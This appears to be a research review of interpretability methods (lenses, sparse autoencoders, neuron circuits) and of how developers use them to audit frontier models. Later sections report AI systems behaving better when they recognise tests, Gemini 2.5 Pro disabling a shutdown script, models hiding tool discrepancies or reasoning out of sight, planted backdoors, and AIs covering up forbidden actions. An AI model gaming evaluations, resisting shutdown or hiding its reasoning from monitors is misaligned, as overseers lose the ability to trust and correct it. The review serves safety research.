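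Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results with the original lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports a largely successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. In a comment on the review, a reader describes using the lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only counted words scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin set in advance.

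*J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, with either 30 or 150 text sequences. One measure was how highly the lens ranked the correct answer. The poor result there is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens, as it is not meant to anticipate the output. But the J-lens also did worse on a second measure, where it should do better according to the theory behind it. The original study used much larger models, so the lens may not work well on one as small as GPT-2.

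### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

| | SAE | NLA | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Concepts that have a latent, which excludes many rare ones | Potentially anything expressible in words, but with no guarantee of mentioning a given concept | Mostly concepts with a one-token name that the model could readily say |
| Cost | High for training and labelling, low for each activation | High for training and for each activation | Low for both |
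| Readability | A list of latents that need labels | Sentences | A ranked list of words |
| Risk of invention | Wrong or overly broad labels | High, especially for specific details | Low, though some readouts make no sense |

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for signs that the model was making something up, which persist over a long passage, but poorly for a secret word that was prominent at only one position.

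Reading an activation with a Jacobian lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and 10 prompts are almost enough to build the lens. The reviewer's team built one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 processors.

An SAE latent or a token direction only gives a score, through a simple calculation on the activation, so it cannot invent details. A verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may add conclusions that the model under study never reached. The same ability lets an NLA express relationships for which no latent or single token exists.

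Gurnee and colleagues also gave an auditing agent each of the three tools. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some cases. The J-lens did much worse on replies in the wrong language and on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers). The reviewer was not confident in the reference answers because they relied on NLAs.

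One method can suggest an explanation and another can test it. During the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question and influenced the answer more than the latent for the tool's 92. The NLA explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user.

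## 2026: the return to neurons

SAEs, transcoders and NLAs all put a second trained model between researchers and the model they want to understand, and its faults can end up in the results. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself. However, Anthropic (2023) had justified SAEs by arguing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and OpenAI's low label scores that same year supported this view. In 2026 several teams returned to neurons with newer models and better tools, and their results were much more encouraging.

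### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many neurons and how many SAE latents it takes to account for a simple behaviour. The main test is subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B should score "have" above "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" above "have" after "The secretary near the cars". The measure, *m*, is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

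A circuit is a set of units that should account for *m*. To test one, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

where "no units" means that every unit is at its average. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 with no units and 3.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit to its average and leaves everything else intact. Despite the name, a good circuit scores close to 0, because little of the preference should remain without it.

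Earlier comparisons had usually represented an MLP layer by the coordinates of its output vector rather than by its neurons' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the layer's output, so one important neuron shows up as small changes in thousands of coordinates. Neurons are also a more natural unit because the activation function works on each one separately, which is not true of the output coordinates. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap between neurons and SAEs.

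The rest of the gap came from the method for finding important neurons. Ablating each neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate its effect from a gradient:

attribution = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered one) × (change in m per unit of activation)

If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "secretaries" and 1 for "secretary", and a gradient of 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. This estimate is accurate only for small changes in activation. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can still be noisy in deep models.

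Their alternative, RelP, needs one backward pass. Like the R-lens, it treats some factors as constants, in this case the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of the Swish function. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the ordinary calculation assigns the whole product, 6, to each, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient assigns 3 to each, so the total equals the product. These changes affect only the ranking of neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

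With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching latents from the Llama Scope SAEs. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion. The number is small partly because the task is narrow. Setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between two verb forms, not how it produces a sentence.

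A small circuit is useful only if people can understand its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Transluce's existing neuron labels. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the most likely answers. They picked 23 of these with meaningful labels, which fell into the same kinds of groups as the latents in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

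Scaling the activations of one group at a time changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

The match is striking because the model and the units were different and nobody had to train a dictionary. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. Some labels also fit loosely. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also point out that in its circuit-tracing paper, Anthropic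 had not tried its own gradient-based method on neurons, so nobody knew how much the dictionaries added.

### Splitting neurons by their weights

Some neurons still seem to combine several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits such neurons without running the model or reading any text. ROTATE multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors, *w*, by W_U to get a score for every token. It then looks for directions near *w* that strongly affect only a few tokens.

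The measure of this is kurtosis, the average of

((score − mean score) / standard deviation)⁴

If five of ten tokens have a score of 1 and the other five have −1, the kurtosis is 1. If instead one token has a score of 3 and the other nine have −⅓, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the kurtosis is about 8.1. Neurons that an earlier study had identified as representing a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

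ROTATE rotates *w* into a new vector *v* that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w

The first term favours directions that affect few tokens, and the rest of the formula keeps *v* close to the original neuron. The method then hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The researchers call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

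ROTATE was tested on 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A channel counted as faithful if texts written to match its description activated the neuron significantly more than other texts did. Completeness measured how much of the neuron's range of activation the channels explained. The comparison used the SAE latents that best matched each neuron's weights, labelled in two ways. Each cell in the table gives faithfulness, then completeness. For SAEs, the table shows the better of the two results.

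| | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.60 |
| SAE latents | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.42 | 0.37, 0.49 |
| Random | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.20 |

The comparison favours ROTATE somewhat, because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split neurons. The researchers also chose layers where weights correspond well to words, and even there more than half of the Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. Still, in direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as labels written from activating passages, including Transluce's.

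ROTATE assumes that most neurons respond to a mixture of concepts, and in the NeuronScope study, Liu and colleagues produced about five descriptions for each Llama neuron. Neither method shows why those concepts share a neuron.

### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that the different things a neuron responds to share it because they are related. He called this a working hypothesis. The essay disputed the superposition account, which holds that a network puts unrelated things together because they rarely interfere. If that account is right, the combinations are close to arbitrary, and nobody can understand the neurons without first separating the things they combine.

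The argument begins with InceptionV1, the image-recognition model Cammarata and his colleagues used for much of their early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret before, they should have stayed that way. He blames faults in the old architecture, made worse by weak tools.

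Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. This is close to a controlled experiment, though it depends on his own judgement of what is interpretable and concerns image models.

Cammarata's next premise is that the best-known examples were mistakes. *Zoom In* (2020), which he co-wrote, described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The paper proposed that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and says he knows of no other published circuit of that kind. He also now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a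 V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the pairing of "iy" and "do it yourself" was arbitrary.

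The explanation is plausible for this neuron, but one can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps, so the hypothesis is testable only if researchers can observe those steps during training. Even when a neuron's meanings are related, it can be awkward to use, because someone who sees it fire has to work out which meaning applies.

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.33 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. The essay's evidence is only about whether individual neurons have more than one meaning.

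### Ninety per cent with one main job

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Because a gated neuron can fire in either direction, he counts its positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. OpenAI's project had found 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but it used a different standard, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

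The 90% share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on what counts as an activation. Cammarata finds that it rises to about 97% when only strong activations are included, though in small samples. Adding weak activations tends to increase the number of related things a neuron responds to. One neuron's strong activations are about Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people close to him. A *Titanic* neuron responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

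The share also depends on what counts as one job. Similar idioms in two languages could be one job or two. Some apparent extra jobs of the *Titanic* neuron turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Better tools can therefore raise the share by finding real connections, but a researcher who expects a connection may also accept a weak one. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

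Even if the estimate is correct, a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles (2% to 4%) that nobody understands.

### Measurements on a mixture-of-experts model

In November, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token.

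On each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing this 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They therefore concentrated on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

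A small average rise in loss can hide larger damage to particular abilities. Part of the paper covers restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, the weak positive activations that a gated neuron produces when both of its products are negative. Ranking activations by strength therefore seems to discard some that matter for reasoning.

inneratom-ai applied the sparsity test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed on each token nevertheless increased:

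| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% that Goodfire kept also leaves out the shared expert, which the researchers did not alter. With the shared expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router, because a neuron that receives only certain kinds of token will look specialised. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

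To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts of the model use its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect.

This definition makes "one job" less subjective. Two activations belong together if the model produces and uses them in the same way, even if the passages look unrelated. The researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. One neuron has a mode for Colorado and a rare mode for tornadoes, two words that share an ending but that many people would call unrelated.

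The team also included random directions as baselines. This control was important because annotators in Bolukbasi's BERT study had found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. If random directions had equally simple modes, the result would reflect the grouping method more than the neurons.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. To test a description, Tigges and colleagues gave it to a judge model and had the judge predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text, which makes the task easy. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, a vague label such as "American geography" would often be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random ones.

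As with latents, false alarms would be a problem on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron will fire strongly in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

The simulation test is harder. The judge predicts the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the predictions into the model in place of the ablated neuron. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage. If ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were recoverable, the simulated activations would recover about 58. The measure resembles OpenAI's 2023 ablation score. It is better evidence than detection because it gives more weight to mistakes that affect the model, but it does not cover weak activations.

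In another test, a model used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. The descriptions had therefore captured something that activates the neurons, not just a coincidence in the passages the agents had seen. They could still omit other things that activate the same neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic interpreted neurons by their outputs, since a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still make the same contribution each time. One neuron, for example, adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off.

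In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a different claim from Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can respond to several kinds of input and still pass this test if its contribution has one meaning in a given context. The result also depends on the lens, which mostly finds concepts with one-token names and may not reveal a mixture when a neuron contributes something without such a name.

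Another objection to neurons was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so the same output vector might mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes neurons in different layers easier to compare, whereas SAEs trained separately for each layer have no common set of latents.

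They also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms that no single neuron stores it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand how the model recalls it by reading many neurons together.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution about assigning one meaning to a fixed vector. Hewitt trained a single steering direction that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. A neuron always writes along the same line, but at different strengths and in combination with many other neurons, so its effect could change in similar ways.

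Hewitt trained the vectors specifically to have these effects, so the experiment shows that such directions exist, but not that neurons behave like them. It applies equally to neurons and SAE latents. It still suggests testing output labels at several activation strengths and together with the other neurons that are normally active.

### Using neurons in practice

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each purpose, based on the neurons' labels, the passages that activate them and the words the lens finds in their output vectors. Neither method required labelled training examples.

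The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar for SAEs. Neurons are therefore most attractive when somebody can describe a concept but has no labelled examples of it. For steering, the neurons' output vectors did about as well as trained methods.

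Neurons have a clearer advantage for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network, so researchers can compare each neuron directly with its earlier version. A crosscoder has to learn which features correspond, and this process produced the false "chat-only" latents. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons directly in models trained to have hidden problems, including backdoors and traits picked up from seemingly unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had, and that the neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours.

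They also examined models that developers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge with something like a backdoor instead of removing it. A test that only asks the model questions could easily miss the difference.

### Neurons or dictionaries?

Researchers who had worked on other approaches were less enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay than many readers online. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises several responses reported by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the transcoder paper, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands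 less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Much of the disagreement with dictionary learning is about this question. In Bricken's one-layer model, for example, the neuron closest to the Arabic latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This fits Cammarata's view that small networks use broader categories, but labelling every neuron correctly would not have revealed the direction for Arabic script. Neurons may be sufficient if larger models have enough of them for such distinctions, but something like a dictionary will still be necessary if those models combine neurons to make ever finer distinctions.

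The texts used in a study can also affect the answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, where safety problems are likely to appear. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. As a simple baseline, it proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

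A fair comparison would take neurons, latents and random directions from the same layers of one model and give them all to the same explainer. It would test the explanations on weak activations and near misses, and compare units that fire about equally often. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, but a high score for neurons would not show how they compare unless latents and random directions went through the same procedure.

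Labels should also help researchers find the units that control a behaviour. In 2023, Huang and colleagues chose GPT-2 XL neurons by their labels and swapped the neurons' activations, but on most tasks the effect was about the same as for random neurons. Repeating this experiment with the new neuron descriptions, and with an equal number of labelled latents, would show whether either kind of label now identifies what the model uses.

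Researchers could test Cammarata's explanation for the remaining mixtures by choosing neurons that look polysemantic at the end of training and tracing them back through earlier saved versions of the model, which some developers publish. Recursive generalization predicts intermediate steps like the one from "iy" to "diy". If many neurons instead acquired a second, unrelated meaning with no such step, and later layers used both meanings, that would favour superposition. The people judging whether two meanings are related should not know which pairs came from the model's neurons and which were put together at random.

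## 2025–2026: feature discovery inside frontier models

Outsiders can study neurons and latents only in models whose weights are public, so most public knowledge of how the most capable models work internally comes from their developers. Developers often publish these findings in system cards, the reports released with new models.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included, for the first time, evaluations that used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. They helped with a problem described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The perfect score was therefore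 little evidence of how the model would act elsewhere.

According to the summary of the investigation in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", fired more often as post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, went on. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such latents fired on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. This suggested that the model represented the emails as artificial, but not that this affected its behaviour.

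Anthropic's researchers tested whether these representations had an effect by steering the model away from them. They took some of the steering directions from SAE latents and others from contrastive pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they introduce a scenario as fiction or as real. As in difference-in-means, the difference between the activations on the two prompts gives a direction, and researchers can subtract a multiple of it from the model's activations during the test.

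With this steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the resulting rate of misaligned behaviour at roughly 8%. According to Transformer, the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

The increase is evidence that the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. But steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the tests, and Google DeepMind describes separating these effects as a core difficulty. The steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

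The SAE helped more with noticing the problem than with correcting it. Its latents showed what had changed during training, but the best steering direction came from a single contrastive pair. Simple methods had also outperformed SAEs in most earlier comparisons where the target was known.

### Monitoring later Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again trained an SAE. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, the SAE was trained on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find which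 latents mattered for a particular action, the researchers estimated each one's effect from gradients.

*Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated pipeline that also used the latents during training. It selected latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking, and periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. The pipeline could detect a concept that never appeared in the model's written reasoning, but only if the SAE had a latent for that concept and that latent had been selected.

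For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its behavioural audit. A judge model then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this score:

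| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures are harder to interpret than the Sonnet 4.5 result. The judge inferred the connection between awareness and choice from the evidence, whereas steering tests a connection by changing the model. The post's objection is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit's other results are too favourable, but readers cannot tell from the 43% by how much.

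### Disclosures about Gemini and GPT

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a Google DeepMind investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro that didn't examine the model's internals. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them all. It sometimes disabled a script to prevent this, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that look inside the model required substantial resources at this size, so the team began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini appeared to be confused by two incompatible instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

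Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

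### Open collections for newer models

Google DeepMind publicly released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. Karne used its SAEs for every layer of the models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The largest model has 62 layers, and Karne used 16,384 latents per layer, or about a million in total. But Neuronpedia provided labels at only four of those layers, which contain about 65,500 latents.

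The dictionaries capture meaning beyond the wording of a text. Karne measured this by dividing the number of latents active on both of two texts by the number active on either. This overlap averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. It was largest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57. Individual labels could still fail in Serbian, so someone who relies on a dictionary's labels can miss information it carries across languages.

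Qwen-Scope (2026) is a similar resource for Alibaba's Qwen models. Such collections are well suited to testing methods, but the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, while Cammarata writes of studying models with up to trillions. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* mentions SAEs that work on a model with 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as that Gemma model. This is evidence that SAEs can be trained on models this large, but it doesn't show how much of the model the latents cover.

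### Why frontier models are harder

A dictionary fits the activations of one model, so developers have to train another for each newly pretrained model. For a model like GPT-4, a single dictionary can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Natural language autoencoders have the same drawback, since each begins as a copy of the model it describes. Shone and Dunlap point out that neurons need no additional training, so they largely avoid this problem. Someone still has to describe each new model's neurons, but AI agents can do much of that work.

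Cost also limits how many layers the dictionaries cover. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mythos Preview each covered one layer, which can be enough to detect a concept but not to follow how the model computes with it. Neurons can be studied in every layer without training a dictionary. Text explanations from a natural language autoencoder help less, because the autoencoder reads only the layer it was trained on. In Anthropic's auditing game, the choice of layer determined whether the explanations mentioned reward models at all.

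Mixture-of-experts models reverse this advantage. If each layer has 256 experts with 512 neurons each, and the router sends each token to eight experts, a token passes through only 4,096 of the layer's 131,072 neurons. Forty such layers contain about 5.2 million neurons, which would cost about $240,000 to label at the 4.6 cents per neuron that Transluce paid for Llama. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives only one token in 32, so collecting the same number of examples for a neuron takes 32 times as much text. An SAE or a natural language autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't have this problem, because adding experts doesn't make the residual stream vector longer.

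Agent transcripts can be too long for a person to inspect every activation. If a transcript has 100,000 tokens and 50 latents are active on each, one layer gives five million activations. Inspecting each for one second would take more than eight months of full-time work. Sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool use also make an agent's behaviour more complicated than a single prediction, such as the one token that an attribution graph explains. Google DeepMind considers this added complexity a major obstacle to complete reverse-engineering.

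Developers have responded by automating the reading, as in the Mythos audits. In June 2026, Anthropic also presented preliminary work on turn-averaged SAEs, which summarise a whole conversation turn rather than each token. Text explanations make a suspicious moment easier to understand once someone has found it, but producing them for every token takes too much compute.

Important concepts may also be too rare to have a latent. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure, about 3% of a billion, seems to include dead latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, or 1.2% of a billion. Text explanations can name a concept that has no latent, but they won't necessarily do so. Neurons may help if a few of them represent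 the concept. Otherwise, researchers have to work out which combination of neurons represents it.

Nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model represents, so researchers cannot count what a method misses. They can partly test a method by training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether auditors using the method find it. Success shows only that the method finds problems like the planted one. Google DeepMind considers better techniques for creating models with planted problems one of the field's main advances. Interventions also give incomplete evidence, because when researchers remove one component, others may compensate and hide its role. This problem also affects work on neurons, and text explanations add the risk of invented claims.

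Finally, outside researchers don't have the model's weights, so they cannot repeat the Mythos 5.2 audit or steer the model to estimate the effect the system card omits. Neurons and text explanations give them better tools for studying open models, but not access to closed ones.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the change as a move towards work that researchers can test on current models and connect to a concrete safety goal.

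Part of the reason was disappointment with SAEs. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It now considers relying on this measure a significant mistake, because nobody knew how reducing the error without eliminating it would affect what an SAE could do. The error also showed no sign of going away. The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as detecting harmful requests, where its prediction that SAE probes would generalise better was largely wrong.

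Newer models also gave the team an opportunity to study evaluation awareness, reward hacking and other behaviour that researchers could previously discuss only in theory. The team's main example of how to do this was the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, in which a simple method gave a useful result even though the researchers understood little of what was happening in the model.

The team therefore recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control, and one example is finding a hidden objective. The team advises trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning before more complicated methods. Researchers exploring without a task should check after about two weeks whether their findings help with one. The team still recommends SAEs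 for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

Proxy tasks can mislead as well. In the team's example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to check for such failures regularly. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, objects that this advice does not explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal.

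### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had given more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

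Lindsey emphasises present needs more than the failures of earlier methods. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers will have to monitor activations directly. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and people online and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context led it to act. The team therefore now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not express and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

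The two teams work somewhat differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey prefers to freely explore an interesting behaviour and uses objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end. Google DeepMind regards Lindsey's team as unusually successful at this but doubts that most researchers could succeed without stricter limits. Anthropic is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

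### The case for the fuller programme

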